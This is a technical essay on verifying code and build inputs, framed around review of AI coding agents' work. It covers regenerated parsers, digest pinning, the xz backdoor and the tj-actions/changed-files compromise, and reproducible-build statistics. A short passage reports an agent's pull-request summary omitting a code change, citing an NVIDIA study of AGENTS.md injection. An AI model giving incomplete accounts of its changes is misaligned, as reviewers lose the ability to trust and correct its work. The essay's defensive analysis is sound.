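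1. Review the generator. The team decides which release of PEG.js it trusts, along with the program that runs it and the exact command to use.
2. Review the inputs. The reviewer reads the three new lines of grammar. This is real code review, because a PEG.js grammar can contain pieces of JavaScript that the generator copies into the parser.
3. Pin both by digest. The commit hash of C1 already fixes the grammar. For the generator, the team records the digest of its package, G1, in a reviewed file. SLSA also recommends digests over version numbers for software that a build requires.
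4. Regenerate on a separate machine. A clean machine that the agent cannot access fetches C1, downloads PEG.js, confirms that its digest is G1, deletes parser.js and runs the command.
5. Compare the bytes. If the new parser.js is identical to the one in C1, the test passes. If a single byte differs, the review site refuses the merge.

The machine has to be clean because an earlier job may have left something behind. In an example from SLSA, an attacker's build replaces a standard build tool with a malicious copy, which the next build on the same machine uses.

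Now suppose someone has also edited parser.js by hand so that the query "status:zz9" searches the invoices of all customers. The grammar doesn't include this behavior, so the parser generated on the clean machine doesn't either. The bytes of the two files differ, and the team rejects the change even though nobody has opened parser.js. The same comparison catches innocent edits, such as when an agent fixes a failing test by editing the parser because that may be quicker than editing the grammar. The next person to run PEG.js would erase that fix.

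The comparison script and G1 need a separate review, because an agent that could alter either in the same change could make almost any parser pass the test. The comparison must also cover the whole list of generated files, or someone could add a new file that nothing checks.

A team can avoid the comparison by keeping parser.js out of the repository and generating it during each build. No stored copy can then differ from the grammar, but anyone who builds the program needs PEG.js. Either approach works for minified bundles, but neither works very well for lock files, because their contents also depend on which package versions are available that day. If the agent updates the lock file on Monday and the clean machine regenerates it on Wednesday, a new release in between can change the result.

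### Generators that do not repeat and generators nobody can trust

The test can also fail when nobody has tampered with the generator. JFlex, which writes text-scanning code in Java, puts the date and time in the first line of its output, according to RubyDoc.info. No two runs produce the same bytes, so the comparison would reject every change. Time stamps are one of several reasons repeated builds differ. If the generator has no option to omit the date, the team can exclude that line from the comparison.

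The exception should cover only the date. If the script skips the whole first line, an attacker can close the comment there and put working code after it. The script should replace the date with a fixed value, then require the whole file, including the rest of that line, to match exactly. Frequent false alarms are also dangerous, because people get used to overriding a test that fails for no good reason.

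An untrustworthy generator causes the opposite failure, where the test passes when it should fail. If the release of PEG.js with digest G1 inserts a back door into every parser it writes, the agent's machine and the clean machine will produce the same back door, and the bytes will match. Pinning the generator prevents a later swap but doesn't help if the release already had the back door when the team chose it. Adding more machines doesn't help either if they all run that release.

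The team then has to rely on its review of the generator, which is often a much larger program than the parser it writes. SLSA 1.0 left compromised build software out of its scope. Besides pinning, it suggested applying its own requirements to each tool, but it had no standard method for doing so. Reviewing a popular and rarely updated generator may still be worthwhile, because one careful review covers every parser the team generates with it.

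### Why a prompt is not source

If reviewers treated a language model as another generator, the prompt would take the place of the grammar, and they could read a paragraph of English instead of several hundred lines of code.

A team that regenerated a language model's code and compared it with the original would reject nearly every honest change. Language models normally pick each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt gives different code on each run. Even with this randomness turned off, small rounding differences can change the output, and the vendor may update or withdraw the model. An agent's work also depends on the files, web pages and test results it read along the way, which may be different the next day.

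Even if a team kept a copy of the model, its settings and everything the agent had read, and got identical bytes every time, reviewers could not read the prompt in place of the code. Matching bytes would show that the code came from that prompt, but not what the code does. PEG.js, a parser generator, follows fixed rules, so someone who knows them can work out from the grammar which queries the parser will accept. A language model has no such rules, so nobody can work out from "limit how many invoices one customer can request per minute" whether the program will count requests per customer, which is correct, or per network address, which is also a plausible output.

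Reviewers therefore have to read the model's output as they would a colleague's code. The prompt is still worth keeping because it records what someone wanted, and the reviewer can compare the code with it.

Large mechanical changes are an exception of sorts. If the agent has to rename a field in 300 files, it can write a twenty-line script to do it. The reviewer reads the script, a clean machine runs it on the old revision, and the team compares the result with what the agent submitted. Once someone has reviewed the script, it can be treated like any other generator, even though a language model wrote it.

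### Approving a summary

Coding agents usually describe their own pull requests, and a busy reviewer may read the description and little else. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which an agent's summary left out a change in the code. Even without an attack, an agent may describe what it set out to do and fail to mention a file it changed along the way.

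An approval applies to the whole revision, so a reviewer who has read only the summary "adds date ranges to invoice search" has approved every line of C1, including any unrelated to dates. Asking a second model to summarize the change may catch some omissions, but comments and other text in the change can influence that model too.

An ordinary script can give the reviewer a more dependable overview than the agent's description. It can list every file that differs between C1 and main, and show which of them GitHub has hidden, which contain unusual characters, and which generated files the clean machine has reproduced. The script computes the list from C1 itself, so the agent's description does not affect it. The reviewer can use the description to decide where to start reading, and the list to see how much is left.

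## Files and dependencies that enter the build without review

A script that lists the files changed between C1 and main can include only files in the repository. The invoice service's build also uses files from outside the repository, which the hash of C1 does not cover. Someone must approve these files or have grounds to trust them, so the team first has to identify them.

### What goes into the build besides C1

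Suppose the team writes the service in JavaScript and gets its packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. The web library is a direct dependency because a person or an AI agent asked for it by name. It needs 60 other packages, which are indirect dependencies that nobody on the team chose.

| Build input | Example in the invoice service | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Release archives | Source of the compression library in the base image | The library's maintainer, or anyone who controls the download server |
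| Direct dependencies | The web library | Its maintainers, or anyone with their passwords |
| Indirect dependencies | The 60 packages that the web library needs | Their maintainers |
| Base image | The stripped-down operating system | The image's publisher and packagers |
| Automation steps | A ready-made step that lists changed files | The step's author |
| Install scripts | Commands that a package runs during installation | The package's maintainers |
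| Compiler flags | Options for compiling the C code that draws PDF invoices | Anyone who can start a build with custom options |
| Environment variables | The processor type or time zone | The build system's administrators, or an earlier step in the same build |

If the web library has 3 maintainers, the 60 other packages have 40 between them, the base image has 10 packagers and the automation steps have 4 authors, then 57 people outside the company can change the service without changing commit C1. That count excludes the maintainers of the programs inside the base image. After any such change, GitHub still shows the same approval for the same commit hash.

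Build settings are inputs that are easy to overlook. In one SLSA example, a workflow lets whoever starts a build choose the compiler flags. An attacker uses a flag to redefine a macro, a named piece of code that the compiler fills in, and adds malicious behavior without changing the source. A build cache, which keeps earlier results to save time, is also an input. In another SLSA example, an attacker stores a malicious result under the hash of a harmless source file, and a later build uses it.

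Packages can run their own code during the build. In a survey of package managers, Nesbitt points out that a Rust package's build script can read environment variables, call other programs and generate code that depends on the machine's name. Someone who inspects the result on one machine may therefore miss what the package does on another.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression program whose library, liblzma, is part of many Linux systems. According to Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, an attacker using the name Jia Tan spent three years on the project. The attacker used several identities to press the maintainer to accept help, gained the right to change the repository, and made many legitimate contributions along the way. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which Jia Tan released, contained a backdoor.

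Most of the xz backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, identified two compressed files, one of which looked like a deliberately damaged archive. A compression program needs such files for its tests, but no test in version 5.6.0 used these two. Nothing in the repository activated them either, so anyone who built from git got xz without the backdoor.

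The missing piece was in the release archive, a bundle of source files that a maintainer uploads for each version. Release archives often include generated files, such as a configure script that examines the machine and prepares the build, so that packagers don't have to install the tools that generate them. Jia Tan's archives also contained an altered copy of build-to-host.m4, a configuration helper file that the git version of xz did not use. The added lines and their comments looked like ordinary configuration code.

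When a packager built xz from one of these archives, the attack ran as follows:

1. During configuration, the altered helper searched the source files for a marker and found the "damaged" test file.
2. It swapped a few characters to repair the file, decompressed it and ran the result as a script.
3. This script extracted a second script from the other test file by discarding filler and substituting characters.
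4. The second script stopped unless the build was for Linux on a 64-bit x86 processor, used the GCC compiler and the GNU linker, and was part of a Debian or RPM package build.
5. If the machine passed, the script edited the build instructions so that the compiling step linked a ready-made malicious object file into liblzma.

The script recognized an RPM build by an environment variable, RPM_ARCH. A developer who compiled the same archive by hand would have got a clean library. Freund thinks the attacker limited the backdoor to package builds to make it harder for investigators to reproduce.

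The backdoor targeted sshd, the server program that lets people log in to a machine remotely. sshd does not use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report its status to systemd, which starts the system's services. The systemd library loads liblzma. As sshd started, the backdoor replaced the address of a function that checks login keys with the address of its own code. According to Malka, an attacker with a particular key could then run any command on the machine.

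Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He had noticed that ssh logins on his Debian machines were using too much processor time and that valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to the backdoor's search through tables of function names in memory. He first suspected Debian's package, but then found the same code in the original release archives. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. Most distributions that had taken the new versions had put them only in pre-release editions.

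Attackers had already tampered with release archives between 2010 and 2011, when they broke into the servers that distributed ProFTPD and vsFTPd, two file-transfer programs, and offered backdoored releases for several days (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, *Not In My Git Yard*, 2026). Anyone who entered ":)" as the user name could take full control of a machine running the altered vsFTPd.

### Which comparisons would have caught it

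Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the altered helper file. Someone proposed such a check for NixOS, a Linux distribution that had shipped the malicious xz. Malka, a NixOS developer, thinks the check would not work in practice because legitimate archives also differ from their repositories. He cites curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, who considers the difference a feature because it lets him include manual pages and configure scripts. A packager would have had to find one malicious file among many harmless generated ones.

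The packager could instead regenerate the archive from the repository and compare the two. The database project PostgreSQL has made this possible for its own archives. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, tried it for an xz release but gave up because he could not recreate an environment with what seemed to be the right version of Gettext, one of the tools involved. The method works well only if the maintainer prepares for it, and packagers could not count on that for xz because the maintainer was the attacker.

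Repeating the build from the same archive does not reveal malicious code already in that archive. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that a build can be reproducible and still start from compromised source. Independent rebuilders using Jia Tan's archive under the same conditions would all have produced the same backdoor.

Malka proposes building the program twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from the archive that GitHub generates from the repository, then comparing the compiled libraries. Differences in manual pages no longer matter, because they don't affect the libraries. NixOS can't use GitHub's archive for its first build of xz, because that requires Autoconf, the tool that generates the configure script, and Autoconf depends on xz. But NixOS can build xz again from GitHub's archive once Autoconf is available.

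With a clean version of xz, the two builds produced identical libraries. They also did so with the backdoored version, because NixOS does not set RPM_ARCH, which left the backdoor inactive. The libraries differed only after Malka set the variable. The library built from the maintainer's archive was then 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained an extra function that other investigators had already linked to the backdoor.

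The check would therefore have found nothing on NixOS as it was, but the backdoor did not endanger NixOS users either. The comparison has to be made under the conditions in which people will use the program. If Debian's packagers had compared two builds made with their usual settings, they would probably have found the difference, provided the builds were otherwise repeatable. Malka checked 17 snapshots of the NixOS package collection from 2017 to 2023, and the xz build was repeatable in all of them.

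*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each phase of a build in a sandbox that can access only the files that phase should need. This would have kept the backdoor out without any comparison. Compiling needs source code but not test data, so the hidden script could not have extracted the object file from the tests. The safeguard depends on someone setting these limits correctly, which is harder for projects whose builds mix the phases.

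Kokkonis and colleagues' tool, Lily, runs the old and new releases of a program on automatically generated inputs and flags unusual new requests to the operating system. It caught 83% of backdoored releases on average, with false alarms on 4.3% of safe ones. They believe it would have stopped the ProFTPD and vsFTPd attacks, but do not claim this for xz.

Distributions have also begun to check where their source comes from. Reproducible Builds (2025) reports that Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum created orig-check, a service that tries to regenerate original source archives and compares them with the ones Debian ships. The service can reveal a mismatch, but it doesn't stop a Debian developer from uploading an altered archive, and users might then blame the original project for the changes. Candau described Arch Linux's decision to use more transparent package sources as a response to recent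 supply chain attacks.

### Names that can move

The xz attacker changed the contents of a new release. An attacker can also make an existing name refer to something different, whether it is the tag "invoices:1.4" used at deployment or a name in a build script.

The invoice service might specify version "^4.2.0" of the web library from npm, which allows 4.2.0 or any later version below 5. Monday's build of C1 uses 4.2.0, but if the maintainers publish 4.3.0 that evening, Tuesday's build of C1 uses 4.3.0. Specifying "latest" would allow even version 5. An exact version number is safer because npm normally does not let maintainers replace a published version, but the build then relies on npm to enforce that rule.

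GitHub Actions lets teams use automation steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. For example, a workflow file might use "tj-actions/changed-files@v35", which lists the files that a proposed change affects so that a team can run only the relevant tests. Here "v35" is a git tag, which anyone with sufficient access to the action's repository can point to another commit.

On 14 March 2025, at 16:57:45 UTC, someone pointed all 361 of the changed-files action's tags to one malicious commit, according to Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*. The commit message described the change as routine lock file maintenance. Workflows that used any of the tags downloaded the new code on their next run. The code searched the build machine's memory for secrets, such as access keys, and printed them in the build log, which anyone may be able to read if the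 repository is public.

According to the security advisory reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the attack affected more than 23,000 repositories. StepSecurity, which discovered the attack, gives the same figure for repositories that used the action, as quoted in Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. Far fewer seem to have leaked anything. Vumetric's *GitHub Action supply chain attack exposed secrets in 218 repos* (2025) reports an estimate of 218 without saying who made it.

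CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, says the attackers may have got in through another action, reviewdog/action-setup, which was compromised at about the same time. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attackers first targeted an open-source project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages there, and Unit 42 believes they then moved on to the larger attack.

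In the invoice service, the workflow file is part of C1, so a reviewer may well have read and approved the line ending in "@v35". On 15 March, that line had not changed since the review. If the build had access to the registry's password, a stranger could have obtained it from the log and used it to upload their own image.

### Pinning by digest

A team can prevent this kind of substitution by using a digest to refer to each input. For npm packages, the lock file already holds the digests, including those of indirect dependencies, and npm rejects a download whose bytes do not match. For a base image, the team replaces the tag with the image's digest, and for an action, it uses the full commit hash. A workflow that already referred to changed-files by the hash of a clean commit would have kept running that commit throughout the attack.

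An action pinned to a commit hash may call another action by tag, and Nesbitt notes that GitHub Actions has no lock file to record the full set of actions. The team has to check each action for such calls or avoid using that action.

As with the parser generator, pinning doesn't protect against an input that was already bad when the team chose it. NixOS's build recipe for xz included the SHA-256 digest of the release archive, but that archive was backdoored, so every download of it matched. A digest ties an approval to a specific input, but someone still has to review that input. When an agent updates a lock file, the reviewer sees one digest replace another and has to compare the contents of the old and new packages to learn what changed.

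### Vendored copies and builds without a network

A team can make those contents part of the review by vendoring its dependencies, which means copying them into its own repository. The hash of C1 then covers the web library and the 60 packages that come with it, and an update appears in the diff as changed lines of code. But the diff may be tens of thousands of lines long, and if nobody reads it, vendoring gives little more protection than a lock file. Someone can also edit a vendored copy by hand, so the team should check that it still matches the published package.

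Vendoring also protects against packages disappearing. Malka's *Publications* summarizes work with Nanni and others on F-Droid, a catalog of open-source Android apps. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced exactly, and succeeded with 83%. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures.

Neither a lock file nor a vendor folder guarantees that the list of inputs is complete, because a build script can download something that is on neither. A build without network access exposes such downloads. The build system works in two stages:

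1. It downloads every listed input and checks its digest.
2. It disconnects the network and runs the build using only those inputs.

If an install script in one of the 60 packages tries to fetch a program from a web server, the second stage fails, and the team has to add the program to the list or remove the package. A team that can't yet disconnect its builds from the network can at least record what the builds download. Nesbitt reports that developers of OSS Rebuild, Google's service for rebuilding open-source packages, have added a network proxy to find hidden downloads.

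Disconnecting the build from the network would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because the release archive contained everything the backdoor needed. It might not have stopped the changed-files attack either, because that attack revealed secrets through the build log. The remedy for that attack, besides pinning, is to keep passwords and keys out of any job that runs third-party code.

### How often packages differ from their repositories

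The code a reviewer sees in the web library's GitHub repository may differ from what npm delivers. Nesbitt explains that a maintainer can upload any archive to npm, and that the lock file's digest confirms only that the archive has not changed since. Some differences are normal. For example, the npm package for Vite, a tool for building websites, contains generated files that are not in its git repository, according to *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (2026).

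To compare a package with its repository, someone has to find the repository and the commit that the maintainer used, package that commit again and examine the differences. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues automated this in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) for 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI (for Python), Crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). They counted a package as verified if it matched byte for byte, if only archive metadata (such as file dates) differed, or if the remaining differences were in known files and fields that do not run.

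Between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds passed, depending on the registry. The share of all published packages verifiable this way is lower, because the test excluded the 14.7% to 42.4% of packages that had no valid link to a repository. Finding the right commit was the biggest obstacle. Most of the remaining mismatches came from unpinned tools and dependencies, files generated by the automated build, and changes to the source.

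In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages without compiled parts, using two tools that succeeded for 68.0% and 56.5% of the releases. Ignoring comments and formatting, the Python files in the published package matched the repository for 83.9% of one tool's rebuilds and 93.8% of the other's. A mismatch did not show that the package was malicious, since a build can legitimately rewrite files and the tool sometimes chose the wrong commit. For freezegun 1.5.2, for example, one tool chose the commit that had started the release process. That process then made another commit to update the version number, so the tool built version 1.5.1.

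These rates are so low that rejecting every package that fails to match would exclude many legitimate ones. A team can still automate the comparison and have someone examine the failures, giving priority to packages that run install scripts and, above all, to those that previously matched.

### Does pinning delay security fixes?

A lock file can keep a vulnerable dependency in the build if nobody updates the pins. Suppose the web library's maintainers fix a serious security hole in version 4.2.1. With a version range, the invoice service gets the fix the next time someone builds it, whereas with a lock file, every build uses the vulnerable 4.2.0 until someone changes the entry. A small team that pins everything and never updates the pins may well be worse off than one that accepts updates automatically, because known holes are easy to attack.

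But a version range lets in a malicious release as quickly as a fix, and the fix still doesn't reach a running service until someone rebuilds and deploys it. After the changed-files attack, the Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse iceoryx] Security Breach in tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action* advised projects to replace tags with commit hashes and let Dependabot propose updates. Dependabot is GitHub's tool for opening pull requests when a dependency has a new version. Using hashes then delays an update only for as long as the team takes to review and merge the pull request.

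Merging every proposed update as soon as the tests pass is almost the same as using a version range, except that the team has a record of which bytes each build used. It is better to review security fixes the same day and let routine updates wait about a week. The malicious version of changed-files was available for about a day, so a team that waited would have avoided it. Waiting a week would not have been enough against xz, whose backdoor went unnoticed for weeks.

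## Rebuilding from source and comparing the result

Suppose the team has approved C1 and pinned every other build input. The image D1 still may not have come from these inputs alone, because an implant on the build machine, like the one at SolarWinds, could have altered the program during compilation. If another organization builds C1 from the same inputs on its own machine and gets the same bytes, an attacker could have altered D1 only by compromising both machines in the same way. The comparison works only if untampered builds of C1 always produce the same bytes, and many programs don't build that consistently.

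### What the definition fixes

Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". For the invoice service, the parts of this definition mean the following:

- Source code: one fixed revision, C1.
- Build environment: the dependencies and their versions, the compiler flags, and any environment variables that affect the output. The team decides which attributes are relevant, and the project advises keeping the set small. If the output depended on the processor model, for instance, every rebuilder would have to buy that processor.
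- Build instructions: the exact commands to run.
- Specified artifacts: the files that have to match, here the container image. Build logs usually don't count.
- Any party: the build must not need a secret, such as a private key that only the team holds.

According to notes from a discussion of the definition, members of Reproducible Builds also agreed that the comparison should not require a specialized program. If something must be removed for two results to match, the build itself should remove it, and the artifact should still work afterwards. Anyone can then compare the two digests with standard tools, without trusting a program that ignores some of the bytes.

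OpenSSF's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* distinguishes a reproducible build from a verified one, which someone has independently repeated. A company can truthfully call its build reproducible even if no outsider has tried to reproduce it.

### Why honest builds differ

Most of the causes below come from Reproducible Builds' *Variations in the build environment*, which lists sixteen.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Cure |
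|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date into a file | Give all tools the same fixed date |
| File order | A script takes files in whatever order the disk returns them | Sort the list |
| Build path | The compiler records the folder it worked in | Always use the same folder, or record relative paths |
| Locale | Language settings change sorting or text encoding | Use one locale and encoding for every build |
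| Parallelism | Jobs that run side by side finish in a different order each time | Sort the results before writing them |
| Random identifiers | A tool gives each build a new random number | Compute the identifier from the contents, or fix the random seed |
| User and machine details | The build copies in a user name or the kernel version | Leave them out |
| Embedded signatures | The signature inside the file depends on the signer's key | Store the signature separately, or add it after the comparison |

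Some causes of differences between builds are hard to guess. The package gnustep-base contained the name of whoever built it. The build of ipadic, a Japanese dictionary, saved a block of memory to a file without clearing it first, so the file included whatever the memory already held.

Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2024), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, counted 422 documented issues as of November 2023. Timestamps accounted for 30%, randomness for 17% and paths for 16%. One issue can affect a single package or hundreds, so these shares don't show how many packages each cause affects.

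The usual cure for timestamps is SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable that holds a time in seconds since the start of 1970. Tools that support it write this time instead of the current one. Archives need a little more care because they also store each file's owner and position. For tar, a common archiving program, Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* recommends a command along these lines:

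```
tar --sort=name --mtime="@${SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH}" \
    --owner=0 --group=0 --numeric-owner -cf invoices.tar build
```

The first option sorts the files by name, the second gives them all the same date, and the rest replace the owner's name with the number zero. The GNU tar manual also advises running tar under a fixed locale. Its version of the command changes only dates later than the chosen one, so source files, which should be older, keep their original dates, and files created during the build get the chosen date.

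### How one timestamp changes the digest

Suppose the invoice image contains one compressed file, and the compression tool writes the current time into four bytes of the file's header. Everything else in the build is repeatable. The team builds C1 at noon UTC on Monday, 5 October 2026, and another organization rebuilds it at noon on Tuesday.

| Build | Time written, in seconds since 1970 | Header bytes | Image digest |
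|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1791201600 | 40 91 c3 6a | D1 |
| Tuesday | 1791288000 | c0 e2 c4 6a | D2 |
| Tuesday, with the date set to Monday noon | 1791201600 | 40 91 c3 6a | D1 |

The first two compressed files differ in three bytes, so the images have completely different digests. Nobody can tell from D1 and D2 alone whether the difference is a harmless date or a back door. When the rebuilder sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to Monday noon and the tool uses it, the three bytes change back and the digest is D1 again.

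For later releases, the team should set the variable to the time of the commit. Anyone with C1 can look up that time, but the rebuilder had to ask the team when Monday's build ran.

Container images need two further settings. According to Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, Docker's image builder doesn't rewrite the dates of files inside an image unless the team enables this, because rewriting takes extra time. The apt-get command, which installs Debian packages, ignores the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH variable and fetches whatever versions are current, so the team has to point it to an archive of Debian as it was on the chosen date.

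### A rebuild step by step

1. Record the environment. When Debian builds a package, it writes a .buildinfo file that lists the source, the resulting packages and the exact version of every package used in the build. For the invoice service, the record would contain C1, the digests of the compiler and base image, the build command and the date. The lock file is already part of C1.
2. Rebuild elsewhere. A machine that the team doesn't control fetches the same inputs, checks their digests and runs the same commands. It must not reuse any intermediate files from the original build, since an implant could have altered them.
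3. Compare the bytes. The rebuilder computes the digest of its own image and compares it with D1.
4. Examine any differences. The usual tool is diffoscope, which unpacks both artifacts layer by layer and shows in readable form where they differ. In the example, it would lead the team to the compressed file's header.

Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition* points out that a .buildinfo file alone doesn't show that a build is reproducible, because repeating the build could give a different result each time.

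*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) describes a site where Debian automates these steps. A program called rebuilderd recreates the recorded environment for each package that Debian distributes and builds the package again. It needs the old versions of every build dependency, so someone has to keep them. Drexel and colleagues note that Debian's archive of these goes back to 2005, and that smaller projects can't afford to run one.

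Drexel and colleagues set up a rebuilderd server for Arch Linux. It looks for new packages every five minutes and retries those that fail to match, waiting longer before each attempt. The failures led them to a previously unnoticed, security-relevant packaging mistake in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites.

Retrying is worthwhile because a result can change by chance. In Reproducible Builds' *build history of ruby-google-apis-storage-v1 on amd64*, one version of the package failed four tests in a row and then passed the next, all within about sixteen hours in February 2026. One failure was on the same pair of machines as the success. A team that had run only the last test would have called the build reproducible.

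### Signatures and other parts that cannot match

A rebuilder who doesn't have the publisher's private key can't recreate a signature stored inside the artifact. In *concrete steps for improving apt downloading security and privacy*, Steiner (2014) proposed putting signatures inside Debian packages. Paul Wise objected that a package's digest would then depend on who had signed it. He preferred separate signature files, which also allow several people to sign the same package. Lunar (2014), who helped start the Reproducible Builds project, added that a rebuilder would need the original signature before the result could match.

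Separate signatures aren't always practical. dbnichol and bluca (2025), two readers of the Linux news site LWN, point out that an embedded signature can't become mismatched with its file, and that some programs accept only embedded signatures. The Linux kernel, for example, expects the signature of a loadable module (an add-on such as a device driver) inside the module's file. LWN also reports that the kernel's build process can generate a new key pair each time and store the public key in the kernel, which makes the kernel itself differ from one build to the next.

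bluca (2025), in *Just strip the signature before comparing the rebuilt artifacts?*, suggests removing the signatures from both modules and comparing what is left. If the rest is identical, the rebuilder can attach the original signature to the new module and should get the original file back. This second step is useful because it accounts for every byte of the published file, including any that the stripping tool might have removed by mistake.

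A comparison that skips an Android app's signature can miss differences that change how the app behaves. Android stores the signature in a signing block, which can also hold other data that the signature doesn't cover. The Reproducible Builds mailing list post *hiding data/code in Android APK embedded signatures* describes an app built to read its own signing block and change its behavior if it finds a hidden payload there. Two copies of the app had the same valid signature but displayed different messages.

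A comparison that ignores the whole signing block would treat these two copies as equal. Copying the published block onto the rebuilt app doesn't help either, because this copies the payload too, and the files then match. The comparison program has to read the block and reject any field that doesn't belong to the signature.

Debian Salsa's *Clarify Android/apk situation in docs/embedded-signatures/* explains that an Android app can check who signed it and behave differently depending on the answer. Apps signed with the same key may also be able to read each other's private data. If the rebuilt and published apps match when signatures are ignored, their code is the same, but the rebuilt app may behave differently. The team has to check separately that the right key signed the published app.

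If another part can't match, such as a serial number that has to be unique, the team can treat it like the date in JFlex's output and make an exception for exactly those bytes.

### How much software matches

#### Debian

In May 2026, Debian began blocking new packages from its testing edition if nobody could reproduce them (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). It also blocks updates to existing packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and packages that were already unreproducible may stay for now.

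Levsen reported the results of reproduce.debian.net at that time. In forky, the edition then in development, between 97.0% and 97.7% of the packages for common PC and ARM processors matched what Debian distributes. In trixie, the current stable release, the figure was 95.6% on standard 64-bit PCs. It was only 82.7% for trixie's security updates, a much smaller group with 15 failing source packages. On Levsen's own computer, 60 of the 2,268 installed packages did not match.

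Debian also runs a stress test that builds each package twice, changing conditions such as the date and language settings between builds. In a 2026 count by Reproducible Builds, 95.4% of forky's packages passed on 64-bit PCs, and 3.3% built but produced different results. Most of the rest failed to build. Gevers considers the rebuilds of distributed packages more relevant to users, because they concern the files people install. The stress test is better at finding the causes of future failures.

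In the same message, Gevers warns that Debian's published comparisons can hide the cause of a mismatch. Many packages contain a build ID, which a tool computes from parts of the program. Sometimes the build IDs are the only visible difference, because Debian has moved the data that caused them to differ into separate debugging packages, which the automatic comparison leaves out.

#### nixpkgs

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann tested nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS. During 2024, they rebuilt every package in 17 snapshots from July 2017 to April 2023, 709,816 builds in all, and compared each result with the file that the project's build servers had originally produced.

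More than 99% of the packages in every snapshot still built. The share that matched exactly rose from 69% in the oldest snapshot to 91% in the newest, apart from a drop in 2020 caused by an update that changed how pip, Python's package installer, compiled files. Only 6% of the Python packages matched in June 2020, but 98% did by April 2023. The share of Haskell packages that matched had stayed at around 60%.

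Embedded dates appeared in 14.8% of the mismatches that the researchers analyzed automatically. The four causes they searched for together explained only 19.7%, so most remain unexplained. They also examined 100 changes that had made a package reproducible, and in 93 cases found no sign that the developer had intended this. In 76 cases the change was a routine update. Many packages seem to become reproducible because someone has fixed a tool or the original program.

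Each rebuild used prebuilt dependencies from the project's servers, so the 91% applies to packages built one at a time. If someone built everything from scratch, a dependency that came out different could change every package that uses it. Malka and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen.

#### Language package managers

The rates are much lower for packages in language registries. When Dietrich, White and colleagues rebuilt popular Python packages with two tools, only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files, according to the July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences that fixed rules can explain. Among rebuilds whose source files matched, it accepted 60.2% for the first tool and 78.9% for the second as equivalent.

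Much of the difference from Debian arises because Debian records the environment each time it builds a package, while someone rebuilding a Python package has to guess the tools and often the commit. The research tool VCAligner looks for the commit by comparing file contents instead of relying on version tags. In a test on 2,984 Python packages, the tags led to the right commit only about 85% of the time.

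Packaging tools also differ between registries. The tools for npm and Rust write fixed dates and owners into every archive, so packing the same files twice normally gives the same bytes. Several Python tools don't fix these values. Recent versions of Ruby's tool set a default date and sort the package's metadata. These changes make packing repeatable, but not the build scripts that some packages run.

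App catalogs are somewhere in between. In the study of F-Droid's Android apps, 94% of the versions that still built also matched again, or about 78% of all versions tested. IzzyOnDroid, another Android catalog, had reproducible builds for two thirds of its apps by June 2026, according to Reproducible Builds.

### What independence buys

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the published image and wants n rebuilders to confirm it. If each rebuilder is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, then all n are compromised with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.05 and three rebuilders, that is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

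Now suppose that there is also a probability q of a flaw shared by all the rebuilders, such as a malicious compiler that they all use. If the flaw is present, they all fail together. If it is absent, which has probability 1 − q, they all fail only if the attacker has compromised each of them separately. The total is

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

With q = 0.01, the risk for three rebuilders rises roughly 80-fold, from 0.000125 to about 0.0101. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or q.

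| Number of rebuilders | Risk without a shared flaw | Risk with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0595 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0100 |

The second rebuilder greatly reduces the risk, but the fourth and fifth add almost nothing, because the risk can't fall below q. With three rebuilders, halving q to 0.005 would lower the risk to about 0.0051, which adding more rebuilders could not achieve at the original q.

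The rebuilders can reduce q by using different hosting companies, administrators and operating systems. They can't easily use different compilers, because another compiler would normally produce different bytes and the comparison would fail. A compromised compiler therefore remains a shared flaw, as Drexel and colleagues point out. Rebuilders may also share the software that runs their rebuilds. Debian, Arch Linux and Fedora all use rebuilderd, which Levsen welcomes because it saves a lot of work, but a bug in rebuilderd could affect all three.

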